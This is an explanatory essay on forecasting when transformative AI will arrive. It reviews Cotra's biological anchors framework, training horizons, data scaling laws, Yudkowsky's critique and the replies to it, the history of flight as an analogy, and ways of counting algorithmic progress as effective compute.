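Cotra's case for a long horizon starts with the work a transformative model would have to do. To speed up economic growth tenfold within a few years, it would have to replace workers across much of the economy or do the hardest parts of scientific research. Either would require it to learn things outside its training data about as quickly as a person does.

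Larger models of the present kind might not learn that quickly. Hilton and colleagues extrapolated their results for the game Dota 2 to an infinitely large network and crudely estimated that it would still need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person. (Their models started from nothing, whereas a person already knows a good deal about the world, so the comparison is somewhat unfair.)

Cotra expects that developers will need meta-learning instead, with each example long enough to tell which of two models learns better. By default, she sets *H* to the length of an animal generation, typically months or years.

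She describes two ways to train over such a horizon. Developers could put many copies of a model into a simulated world, where they would compete and cooperate for several subjective years per episode. Or a model could spend a few subjective years proving a theorem or writing a novel, and a person would judge the result. Developers could not wait years for each example, so the model would have to run thousands of times faster than a person and finish in a few hours.

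### Why short examples might be enough

Cotra thinks models trained on short examples could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do. One of her examples is answering customer service calls. A developer would train a model to predict text from the internet, then to predict what human agents said in recorded calls, and finally to get good ratings from customers. The horizon would be at most a few minutes, the length of a call, and probably much less, since most of the training would teach the model to produce sensible English.

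Developers may also be able to train models for harder work without long examples. A supervisor who knows which actions lead to good results later can reward them immediately, as parents praise children for doing homework. People also make big decisions through a series of short reasoning steps, so a model could learn the steps and chain them together. Developers could then train it to imitate the chain's result directly. Some skills also extend to longer tasks without further training. For example, a model that has worked out the rules of arithmetic from short sums can probably do longer ones.

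Even when a task requires some long examples, it may not need many. Cotra imagines a simulated robot that has to learn to control a complicated body and is then rewarded only for walking left for 10,000 steps. The robot would need many examples to learn to walk but very few to learn to keep going left, so the average example could be much shorter than 10,000 steps. OpenAI's Dota program may have been a real case of this. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the program beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because it was so good at fast combat that mediocre strategy was enough.

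The average horizon, *H*, depends on how much of the data has to consist of long examples. If 1% of the examples are a year long, *H* is at least 1% of a year, or nearly four days, however short the others are. Cotra also tries a model with ten possible lengths, from one second to 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, each ten times the one before. A fixed share of the examples has the shortest length, the same share of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on, and all those left at the end have the longest. If the share is 80%, the average is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, which is about 150,000 times as long and raises the training compute by the same factor. No experiment had measured this share. Cotra at first leaned towards thinking that long examples would account for most of the training compute, but ended up very uncertain.

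She also expected developers to get better at shortening horizons, making an *H* of a few minutes more likely by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her calculation leaves out this improvement, so it probably overstates *H* in later years.

### The revised law for data

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured again how much data a language model needs. As Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* sets out, they described the model's average prediction error, or loss, by a formula of the form

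*L* = *E* + *U* / *P*<sup>*u*</sup> + *V* / *D*<sup>*v*</sup>,

where *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, *E* is the error that no model could avoid, and *U*, *V*, *u* and *v* are fitted constants. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too little data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares them to the aperture and exposure time of a telescope, since an astronomer can collect more light by increasing either.

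Training compute is proportional to the product of *P* and *D*, so with a fixed compute budget, raising one means lowering the other. The loss is lowest when *D* grows in proportion to *P*<sup>*u*/*v*</sup>, so *u*/*v* corresponds to Cotra's *α*. Hoffmann and colleagues found that *u* and *v* were nearly equal, which makes *α* about 1, and their best models used about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier experiments did not use a separate training run for each compute budget, with settings adjusted to the run's length, and this distorted their results.

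For 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the revised law requires 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, while Cotra's central values give 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> examples. All else equal, the revision would raise her estimates about ninefold, a delay of about fifteen months at the growth rate of 0.75 orders of magnitude a year used earlier.

But the effect depends on what counts as an example. In a language model each token is one, and its horizon is well under a second. A training step takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out the adjustments. Training then costs

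6 × (3 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (6 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP,

which happens to equal Cotra's printed median for the short range. The data requirement went up, but the horizon is also about a hundred times shorter than her middle value of 32 seconds. The calculation also takes for granted that the data exist. They would amount to 20,000 times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

The law is less certain than its wide use suggests. According to *Now this is forecasting*, Epoch AI tried to reproduce it and found inconsistencies in the data DeepMind had presented. The constants are also hard to measure from published models. If developers all use 20 tokens per parameter, *P* and *D* always rise together, and when *u* and *v* are nearly equal, no fit can separate the effect of *P* from that of *D*. Many developers now train smaller models on much more data than would be optimal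 under the law, partly because small models are cheaper to run.

There was also no theory to justify extending the scaling law to other kinds of task. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, report that no earlier theory could predict the law's exponents for a modern language model. Theirs predicts them, when data is the limiting factor, from two properties of the text: how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token is to guess with more context. If the exponents depend on these properties, they could be quite different for a model that learns to run a company.

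### Experiments on the horizon

Hilton and colleagues tested the formula in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. They trained networks of different sizes on several video games and measured how the best network size grew with the compute budget. It grew as a power of compute, with exponents between about 0.4 and 0.8. Since compute in Cotra's formula is proportional to *P*<sup>1 + *α*</sup>, these exponents correspond to values of *α* between 1.5 and 0.25.

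Going from 10<sup>11</sup> parameters to 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> would take seven times as much data if *α* were 0.25, and more than 160,000 times as much if it were 1.5. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their exponents literally, because some of their models had not trained for long enough, and they think careful measurement might give an *α* of about 1 everywhere. The Epoch AI researcher thinks this is more likely than not.

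To study the horizon separately, they built an artificial task from a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step the model saw a random digit and earned a reward for naming it correctly. Nothing it did affected later steps, so each reward depended only on the latest answer. The experimenters then made the training procedure credit each answer with later rewards as well, over a horizon *h* of up to 256 steps. The extra rewards had nothing to do with the answer and only added noise, so the model needed more examples to reach 99% accuracy. The number was close to

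*a* + *b* × *h*,

where *a* is the data the task would need with immediate feedback and *b* is the extra data for each step of delay.

This supports Cotra's assumption of proportionality only when *a* is small compared with *b* × *h*. Suppose, as an invented example, that a task needs 10,000 examples plus 10 for every step of the horizon. Lengthening the horizon from one step to 1,000 only about doubles the data requirement, to 20,000 examples. Lengthening it from 1,000 steps to a million multiplies the requirement by about 500. Hilton and colleagues don't know whether *a* ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks. If it doesn't, moving from the short range to the medium one would raise training requirements by less than a factor of 1,000.

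Long tasks could also be harder for a reason the experiment leaves out, which is that a model that must complete a long project to earn any reward may never happen to succeed and so have nothing to learn from. The model in the experiment didn't face this problem because it could always see which digit it had to name.

### Training on long tasks since 2025

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the model repeatedly calls a tool, reads the reply and chooses its next action. At the end it gets a reward of 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise. Such rare feedback makes *H* long. If success depends partly on luck, even one complete attempt may not be enough to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement.

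*Elastic Horizon* argues for setting the step limit according to the agent's current competence instead of always allowing the maximum. Training that starts with short tasks and moves on to longer ones is called a curriculum. The Epoch AI researcher had cited curricula and the transfer of skills from other tasks as reasons not to put the full length of a task into Cotra's formula. Developers can train mostly on short examples and less on long ones. In principle one could calculate the compute for each phase separately, but nobody has found a reliable way to measure the horizon of a real task or to divide the task into shorter ones. The researcher concludes that *H* is too hard to estimate for quantitative forecasts, though experience so far favours the shorter ranges.

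A small share of long examples can use most of the training compute. Suppose one example in a thousand is a task that would take a person 16 hours, and the rest are single words that take a quarter of a second. The average is then 58 seconds, well within Cotra's short range, but the long tasks account for over 99% of the compute.

*Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* doubts that training of this kind will be enough for a transformative technology. It cites a claim that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers brings out abilities a model already has instead of creating new ones, and makes its answers less varied. If that is right, the long examples have to come from somewhere else. AI Futures Project points out that they would be hard to collect in bulk, since a billion ten-hour games would take ten billion hours to play and there aren't a billion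 different games.

### The difference from METR's task time horizon

METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, uses the similar term "task time horizon" for the length of task that a finished model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This is different from *H*, but forecasters easily confuse the two. AI Futures Project traces discussion of time horizons back to Cotra's report, but notes in a footnote that she defined the term differently.

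METR's task time horizon can't replace *H* in Cotra's formula, because *H* describes the training, while METR's figure measures what the trained model can do. A model trained only to predict single words might still complete programming tasks that take a person a day. Its *H* would then be under a second and its task time horizon a day. Another model could train on year-long examples, learn nothing from them, and fail at tasks that take a person a minute.

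It can still be indirect evidence about *H*. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. If models can do such work after training mostly on short examples, the case that training requires long ones is weaker. But this inference depends on how developers divided the training, and AI Futures Project could only guess that about 90% was predicting the next word, 9% was short coding problems and essays, and 1% was everything else. METR suggested that reinforcement learning on task outcomes might explain why time horizons have grown faster since 2024. It thought such training might use compute more efficiently than word prediction as tasks get longer, but could not rule out a one-time gain.

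METR's tasks are also mostly programming that a person with the right skills could start immediately. Cotra's argument for year-long examples is about the ability to learn an unfamiliar job over months, which a 16-hour test does not measure.

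## Whether the comparison gives an estimate, an upper bound or neither

A forecaster can use a figure from biology, such as 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain or 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP for evolution, to make three different claims about AI. People often fail to distinguish these claims, although each needs its own support.

| Claim | AI will need | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | About as much compute as the biological figure | When developers first succeed, their methods are about as efficient as biology's, or differ by a known factor |
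| Upper bound | At most as much | By the time developers can afford that much, they have found a method that works with it, and have everything else the method requires |
| Lower bound | At least as much | Developers cannot find a more efficient method than biology's |

The brain's existence seems to give an upper bound on the computation that human-level AI would need with the right software. Carlsmith's figure is a bound only in this sense, and developers may not have that software when they get the hardware.

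A reliable upper bound on the compute needed for human-level AI would give a latest date for its arrival, and a reliable lower bound would give an earliest date. If AI needed between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, effective compute growing by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year would cross that range in 23 years.

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a blogger's review of the dispute over Cotra's report, explains that she saw reasons to treat the cost of one enormous training run as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower bound, so she compromised by making it a central estimate. She argued that it could be an upper bound because somebody will probably have taken this route or a cheaper one by the time developers can afford it. But she also thought that missing datasets, safety testing or regulation could delay developers in the early years even if they had enough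 compute.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known attack on the whole approach is Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", a dialogue in which he argues with invented versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He says that AGI will arrive when the available computing power reaches the amount needed to build it, and that this amount falls as researchers learn more about building minds. Forecasters can project the growth in available power, but he argues that nobody knows how to project the fall in the amount needed.

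His case against using biology to fill the gap has three premises:

1. Brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount an AI needs.
2. Earlier forecasts from biological quantities failed, and switching to a different biological quantity repeats the mistake.
3. Developers will probably reach AGI by a method that forecasters don't yet know, and it will use computation in a way their models don't describe.

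He concludes that a forecaster should not use the biological figure even as the middle of a wide probability distribution.

### Watts and operations

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with an analogy to energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know how food powers neurons and how electricity powers chips, so we can see that comparing their energy use is useless for this purpose. He thinks comparing computation seems better only because we don't know how brains or future AI systems use computation.

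In a reply that Alexander quotes, Karnofsky said he would take a comparison in watts seriously if AI performance improved systematically as power use rose, if machines were approaching the brain's power use just as they began to succeed at vision and speech, and if they had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use. He believes these conditions hold for computation.

This is a good answer to the charge that FLOP are as arbitrary as watts. But even if performance always rises with compute, a forecaster still has to know how much compute human-level performance takes. The comparison with insects could help if it were precise. Cotra judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much compute as a honeybee's brain when running, and was about as impressive. Alexander had no idea what "about as impressive" meant, since the bee and the program do such different things.

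Yudkowsky is very confident that a mind could match a person's with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about 100 steps in a row in a quick act of perception. A chip can take a billion every second. A thousand operations in sequence can always do the work of a thousand in parallel, but often not the reverse, so a brain may need an enormous number of operations for something a chip can do with few. The brain also computes with noisy synapses rather than exact transistors.

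He adds that the brain uses half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its computation. That figure is within the range Carlsmith cites, though one reader of the essay disputed it. The energy figure is weaker support than the argument about sequence, because a brain could waste energy on every signal and still need very few signals.

Together these are strong reasons to reject a lower bound. But they concern what a builder with perfect knowledge could do, and the first AGI may come from people who know much less. Yudkowsky accepts that its makers will use computation less efficiently than a superintelligence would.

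### The record of failure

Moravec's dates passed without human-level AI. Yudkowsky thinks later forecasters each corrected the previous one's choice of quantity but kept the same faulty method. Around 2006, somebody on the internet added up the computation of evolution instead, got about 10<sup>43</sup> operations, and concluded that AGI was far away. Cotra then used network parameters and training runs. Yudkowsky includes himself among those who failed, since in 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date.

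He also suspects that forecasters choose their answer first. According to a rule he credits to Charles Platt, every AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report fits the rule with a median of about 2050. The evidence for the rule is mixed. Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found that it matched the rule poorly. The line matched better after Barnett removed every forecast beyond 2100, a step he called arbitrary, and the typical forecast was then 25 years ahead.

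Even a clear record of failure wouldn't show which step of the argument is wrong. Moravec left out the computation needed for training, which Cotra included. The record also doesn't support Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's forecast is too late, since Moravec's was too early. Alexander points out that Yudkowsky's is the harder case to make.

Karnofsky went further and defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020. He argued that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, the forecast was wrong by decades but still better than the common view that such AI was nowhere near. This defence depends on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows yet.

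### A method nobody has found

History supports the premise about new methods. In Moravec's day, a chess program searched through possible moves and needed little or no training. Yudkowsky describes the entry that won the 2007 progress award in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It combined 107 models because researchers then had no standard way to use much more computation to produce one much better model. Deep learning, which trains large networks with many layers, later provided one. A forecaster in 1988 could not have known that developers would spend millions of times as much computation on training a model as on running it.

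A new method can therefore raise or lower the compute required. Yudkowsky expects it to fall overall because knowledge accumulates. Cotra's model includes a steady fall, but whether a change of method can count as that kind of progress is disputed.

Karnofsky thought a new approach was quite possible but would not assume one would arrive by 2040. In the passage Alexander quotes, Karnofsky noted that deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that neural networks had been a leading contender for much longer. Approaches may have changed more often before 2012 because none of them was working very well. He also would not bet that AGI developed within the next few decades would run on software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's.

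In the dialogue's most important exchange, the Open Philanthropy character asks whether its calculation at least gives an upper bound on the compute needed. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the method can produce human-level intelligence at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the usual methods of 2021, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the ability one might expect of a GPT-4.

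Language models have since become much more capable than GPT-4, with METR reporting a task time horizon of 16 hours in 2026. This is evidence against the suspicion but doesn't quite refute it, because developers added reinforcement learning and other techniques and so did not run the experiment he described. His logical point still holds, because an amount of computation is an upper bound only if it is enough to get the result.

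The character then asks how Yudkowsky can say that the estimate is predictably too high if the method might not work even with all that compute. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" in this objection. He replies that the biological calculation is uninformative on its own terms, and that he has other grounds for believing Cotra's dates are too late.

For readers who still want to start from biology, he suggests using two figures. People who knew nothing about designing minds would have to repeat evolution, which would take about 10<sup>43</sup> operations, while people who knew everything they needed could get by with the computation of a single brain. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls from the higher figure towards the lower, and he estimates that gradient descent has so far reduced it by ten orders of magnitude. He calls this "nothing but a clever argument", and it implies only that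 the requirement will fall, at a rate that is still unknown.

### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had attacked assumptions the report doesn't make. The calculation estimates the cost of one route to transformative AI, brute-force training of a huge network on very demanding tasks, but doesn't assume developers will take it. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees that they almost certainly won't. He expects companies to find uses for narrow systems first, then broaden those systems as data, investment and better designs accumulate.

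His other reply is that the method bounds the date and doesn't pinpoint it. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature and add them up. Cotra's leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, such as how hard it is to collect training data, to build environments in which a model can practise, or to find a breakthrough in design. Karnofsky therefore combines its output with informal judgement:

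| Year | His probability of transformative AI by then | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

His figure for 2060 is 50%. By then, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could think necessary, using models ten times the size of a brain. They would also have had about 40 years to solve everything else, as long as the time between the Apple IIe and his essay. He would be mildly surprised if they failed, which he would normally translate into a 60% to 65% chance of success. He lowers this because he thinks the burden of proof falls on anyone who predicts such a large change.

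By 2100, developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed, but he still allows a one in three chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then. These bounds are very soft. They rest mostly on the judgement that several decades are enough to remove the other obstacles, and the brain comparison can't support that judgement.

The replies also don't fully answer the criticism of Cotra. Yudkowsky objected to using the biological figure as the centre of a distribution, and she did treat her result as a central estimate. Karnofsky's defence works best for people who, like him, use her result more loosely than she did.

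### Whether compute brings its own methods

Carl Shulman's comment on Yudkowsky's essay strongly influenced Alexander. Shulman argued that hardware explained more of the progress in AI, since computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the research workforce by only a few. More computing power also helps researchers find methods by letting them run more experiments, as Moravec had argued.

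Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, reasoned that the biological figure is an upper bound if researchers always find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after that amount becomes available. If biology also uses the best algorithm, researchers will match it when they have as much compute as it does. If biology uses a worse one, they will match it earlier.

In her condition, "best" can only mean the best algorithm that researchers are able to discover. If the brain's algorithm is better than any of those, the bound fails. A third commenter, Charlie Steiner, added that software might change the hardware requirement for AGI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves. Past experience supports Shulman's view for the problems that researchers have solved, but we can't infer from it whether the remaining problems are similar.

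### Alexander's assessment

To show what could be wrong with the method, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist takes its size as the requirement. He believes that it is 350,000 metres across, which is ten times too small. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length every 18 years. He needs 10.8 doublings, so spaceships will arrive in 2052. (Alexander fudged the numbers to land on Cotra's median.)

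The scientist has extrapolated something easy to measure when he needed to discover rockets. Alexander sees the resemblance but notes that computation can partly replace understanding, whereas making a ship longer brings it no closer to being a rocket. A program with unlimited computing power could play perfect Go by searching every possible sequence of moves, even if its author knew very little about the game.

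Alexander was also influenced by Christiano's comparison of natural and artificial designs. Its ratios span five orders of magnitude and change over time, since solar panels were once far worse than leaves and may one day be better on every measure. Still, nature's advantage is usually a few orders of magnitude, and a forecaster can allow for that with wider error bars. Alexander concluded that Cotra's report deserved an update that was not "literally zero", but it barely changed his view because it agreed with surveys and forecasts he already trusted. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he judged that events had vindicated most of the assumptions Cotra's critics had challenged, but not her predicted date in the 2050s.

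Yudkowsky's premise about the differences between brains and machines withstands criticism best. It means the comparison can't give a lower bound, and it makes any narrow estimate hard to defend, though it doesn't make compute irrelevant. The record of failed forecasts gives reason to distrust precise dates, but it can't show whether the next forecast will be too early or too late. The premise about unknown methods matters more for longer forecasts. It was a weak objection to a forecast for the next five years but a much stronger one to a forecast for 2050.

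### Birds and aeroplanes

Engineers had already copied an ability found in nature when they built flying machines, so the history of flight offers a test. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo asks what a forecaster in the late 1800s should have predicted. An optimist could have said that flying machines would follow soon after engines produced as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles. A sceptic could have replied that nobody understood how birds steered or soared, and that evolution had needed billions of generations to produce them.

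Kokotajlo had an assistant collect the power and weight of early engines. Their power-to-weight ratio improved over time, and powered flight came at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. A friend who had read a book on the invention of flight had told him that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds and experimented tirelessly. He concludes that insight determined who would fly first, but that the decade in which it happened depended on engine power.

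He explains this by saying that more power makes the design problem easier. More designs work, so inventors are more likely to find one. With an engine 100 times as powerful for its weight, a clumsy machine with a rotor on each side would fly. Some failed designs still wouldn't work if they were scaled up, though. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with a far better engine.

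He also argues that an animal's complexity is poor evidence of how hard it is to match. If a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for transformative AI, evolution would still have produced the complicated brain we have, because a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal. A longer childhood would give more time to learn, but would also leave the young exposed to predators for longer. An objector therefore has to show both that AI needs a given feature of the brain and that developers won't find it soon after they have enough compute.

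The history of flight also supplies part of the sceptic's case. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* stresses how much the Wright brothers took from nature. They watched birds, worked with simple models of lift, tested them in a wind tunnel and built new gliders from the results. They borrowed a principle but ignored most of the quantities. Aeroplanes use far more energy than birds and don't need to flap. Someone who expected flight only once machines matched a bird's energy efficiency would have predicted it much too late. Balloons, which need no engine to stay up, had carried people since 1783.

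So flight shows that an artificial system doesn't have to match every natural quantity, and supports using one of them as an estimate. But physical laws determine how much power a heavy machine needs to stay in the air, and the same laws apply to a bird. No known law connects FLOP/s with the ability to do science. Knowledge of wings and control also improved in the same decades as engines, so the timing alone can't show that power was the obstacle. Kokotajlo calls the case weak evidence, and wanted a wider study of inventions with natural counterparts to find out whether flight was typical. Alexander gives the contrary example of a telescope, which forms images as an eye does but differs from it by orders of magnitude in every way that matters.

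### If developers find the brain's own method

Some people expect AI to need far less compute than the large training estimates suggest, because they expect developers to find a method more like the brain's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) returns to a scenario commonly discussed a decade or two earlier, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. He calls this "brain in a box in a basement" in the subtitle.

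If a program learned as efficiently as a child, Cotra's lifetime figure of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be enough to train it. A thousand H100 chips running at their rated speed perform that much computation in under 12 days, and at $30,000 each they cost $30 million. Ten chips would take about three years. Yudkowsky would put the computation needed even lower, and imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

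This view makes the brain's FLOP/s more relevant, since a system that works like a brain should need roughly as much compute as a brain. It also makes the hardware trend nearly useless for predicting a date. Google used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a training run in 2022, so if the lifetime figure is right, developers already have enough compute and lack only the right method. An upper bound of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would then be correct for the best method but wouldn't help predict when somebody will discover it.

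The main difficulty is that nobody has shown a learning method like a child's working in a machine. A child's learning algorithm takes little computation to run, but that is not evidence that it will be easy to find.

### Data, bodies and culture

The opposite worry is that plenty of compute won't be enough. The blog post *Why Brains Beat AI* objects to comparing a model's parameters with the brain's synapses. It says brains have an advantage in complexity, plasticity (the ability to change their own connections) and learning from other people.

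Culture is the clearest example of what we leave out by counting only the computation in one brain or one childhood. People 50,000 years ago had brains about the same size as ours, and so presumably about the same FLOP/s, but none of them could read or do algebra. A modern adult's abilities depend on what earlier generations worked out and passed on. Language models get much of this from text, which weakens the objection for knowledge that people have written down. The objection is stronger for skills that people learn by working alongside someone else.

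A body matters because it lets a child choose its own data. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, but a model trained on recorded text can't run that experiment. Developers who want a model to learn this way must build a simulation or a robot. Karnofsky acknowledges that data and environments for some crucial tasks might be extremely hard to get, and that some tasks may not be learnable even with vast amounts of trial and error.

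Kokotajlo constructed a careful version of the objection from data, drawing on Cotra. Transformative AI would have to do work such as managing companies or designing new chips. If it learned this work much more slowly than a person, it would make many expensive mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it learned them. Larger networks need less data to learn a task, but if the existing trend continues, even networks a few orders of magnitude larger would need more than people do. Decades of research have also failed to make small networks learn efficiently, so there is little reason to expect that larger networks will make it possible.

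Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but did not accept it. He hadn't checked its claims and believed some were false. He also suspected that in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that flight would have to wait for better energy efficiency or a solution to the control problem. It turned out that aeroplanes didn't need the efficiency and that control wasn't that hard.

All these objections apply to the upper bound. They are reasons developers with as much compute as the brain might still fail to build human-level AI, but not reasons to think that such AI must use more FLOP than a brain does.

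### The dispute in 2025

In December 2025, Yudkowsky renewed his criticism and extended it to the funders. He summarized his old reply to Cotra: neither of them knew the date, her premises were clearly false, and if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her dates were too late. He also claimed that Open Philanthropy had promoted her forecast and let such views control its grants, and he asked insiders for evidence that people who expected AI sooner had any real power over its funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

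Several people disputed Yudkowsky's account. One replied that many of Open Philanthropy's staff had expected AI in less than 30 years, and that most of its spending on AI safety was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk. Another described a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, in which eight participants gave median dates for AGI between 2024 and 2079. The median of these dates was 2034. These replies are recollections, and the Oxford exercise can't establish how a foundation in California decided its grants. Yudkowsky had also said in advance that he would not count private disagreement as influence. But the replies make it doubtful that 2050 was the working assumption behind most grants.

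In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo recalled changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same framework could give 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that they started from an intuition and looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. A framework this flexible can help two people find the input they disagree about, but neither date is independent evidence for the beliefs that went into it.

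## Effective compute: counting better algorithms as extra computation

Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to predict how the compute needed for AGI will fall. To try, a forecaster must first measure better algorithms and more hardware in a common unit, usually by estimating how much computation a better algorithm saves.

### The exchange rate

If a new training method needs *k* times less compute than an old one to reach the same performance, each FLOP it uses counts as *k* effective FLOP. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) call *k* the compute-equivalent gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They define the method as everything about training except the amount of compute, including the network's design and the balance between parameters and data.

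In the simplest accounting, the efficiency *A*(*t*) is the product of all the gains since the reference year. *GATE* expresses it in effective FLOP per FLOP. One advantage of better algorithms over better chips is that developers can benefit without buying new hardware, because the algorithms make every chip they already own more useful.

A scaling law shows how the exchange works. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and fitted the formula

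*L* = 1.9 + 86.2 / *C*<sup>0.093</sup>,

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute in FLOP and 1.9 is the loss that no model could avoid. The formula gives a loss of 4.7 for 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP and 4.2 for 10<sup>17</sup>. A new method with a *k* of 10 would reach 4.2 with only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. If *k* is the same at every scale, the new method's curve on a logarithmic chart is the old one moved sideways, and a single comparison anywhere along it is enough to measure *k*.

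### Lines of equal performance

On a chart with physical compute on the horizontal axis and algorithmic efficiency on the vertical axis, both marked in orders of magnitude, the combinations that give 10<sup>31</sup> effective FLOP lie on a straight line sloping down at 45 degrees. Developers could reach this line with 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP and the algorithms of the reference year, 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP and algorithms 100 times as efficient, or 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and algorithms 10,000 times as efficient. More spending and cheaper chips move developers to the right, better algorithms move them up, and the forecast date is when they cross the line.

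The same reasoning applies to hardware parity. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines human-level software as software that uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. Human-level AI could arrive before hardware and software have both reached human level, because an advantage in one can make up for a shortfall in the other.

Chess gives two real points on such a line. According to hippke's AI Alignment Forum post *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish plays as well on a 1994 personal computer as Deep Blue did on a supercomputer in 1997.

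To see how much the rates matter, suppose that a target needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run.

| Compute needed for the target | Physical compute | Yearly gain in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 2.5 years | Constant | 1.3 times | 25 |
| Falls to a third every year | Constant | 3 times | 6.3 |
| Falls to a third every year | Quadruples every year | 12 times | 2.8 |

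In the last row, for instance, the wait is log 1,000 / log 12 = 2.8 years. The two growth rates in that row are close to the published estimates that Gundlach and colleagues use for language models, which are 2.83 times a year for algorithms and 4.1 times a year for compute. Even if physical compute never grows, replacing the slow algorithmic rate with the fast one brings the date forward by almost two decades.

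### Algorithms that gain more at larger scale

These calculations assume that *k* is a single number. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption while trying to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They began by removing improvements one at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters gave a factor of 1.67, and a better way of representing word order gave 1.44. Changing how the size of those parameter adjustments varied during training made less than a 5% difference.

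The gains also didn't multiply. Multiplying the separate gains from four improvements made since the first Transformers gives a saving of 3.55 times, but the measured saving was only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might do much worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. A forecaster who multiplies the results of separate experiments will overestimate *A* for the same reason.

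They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. They trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to get within 3.4 of the unavoidable loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. At the training budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the extrapolated factor was about 77.

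The gap grows because the two curves have different slopes. The avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the Transformer and *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by

10<sup>0.093/0.067 − 1</sup> ≈ 2.4.

Removing the later improvements from the Transformer hardly changed its slope, so their combined gain was nearly the same at every scale they tested.

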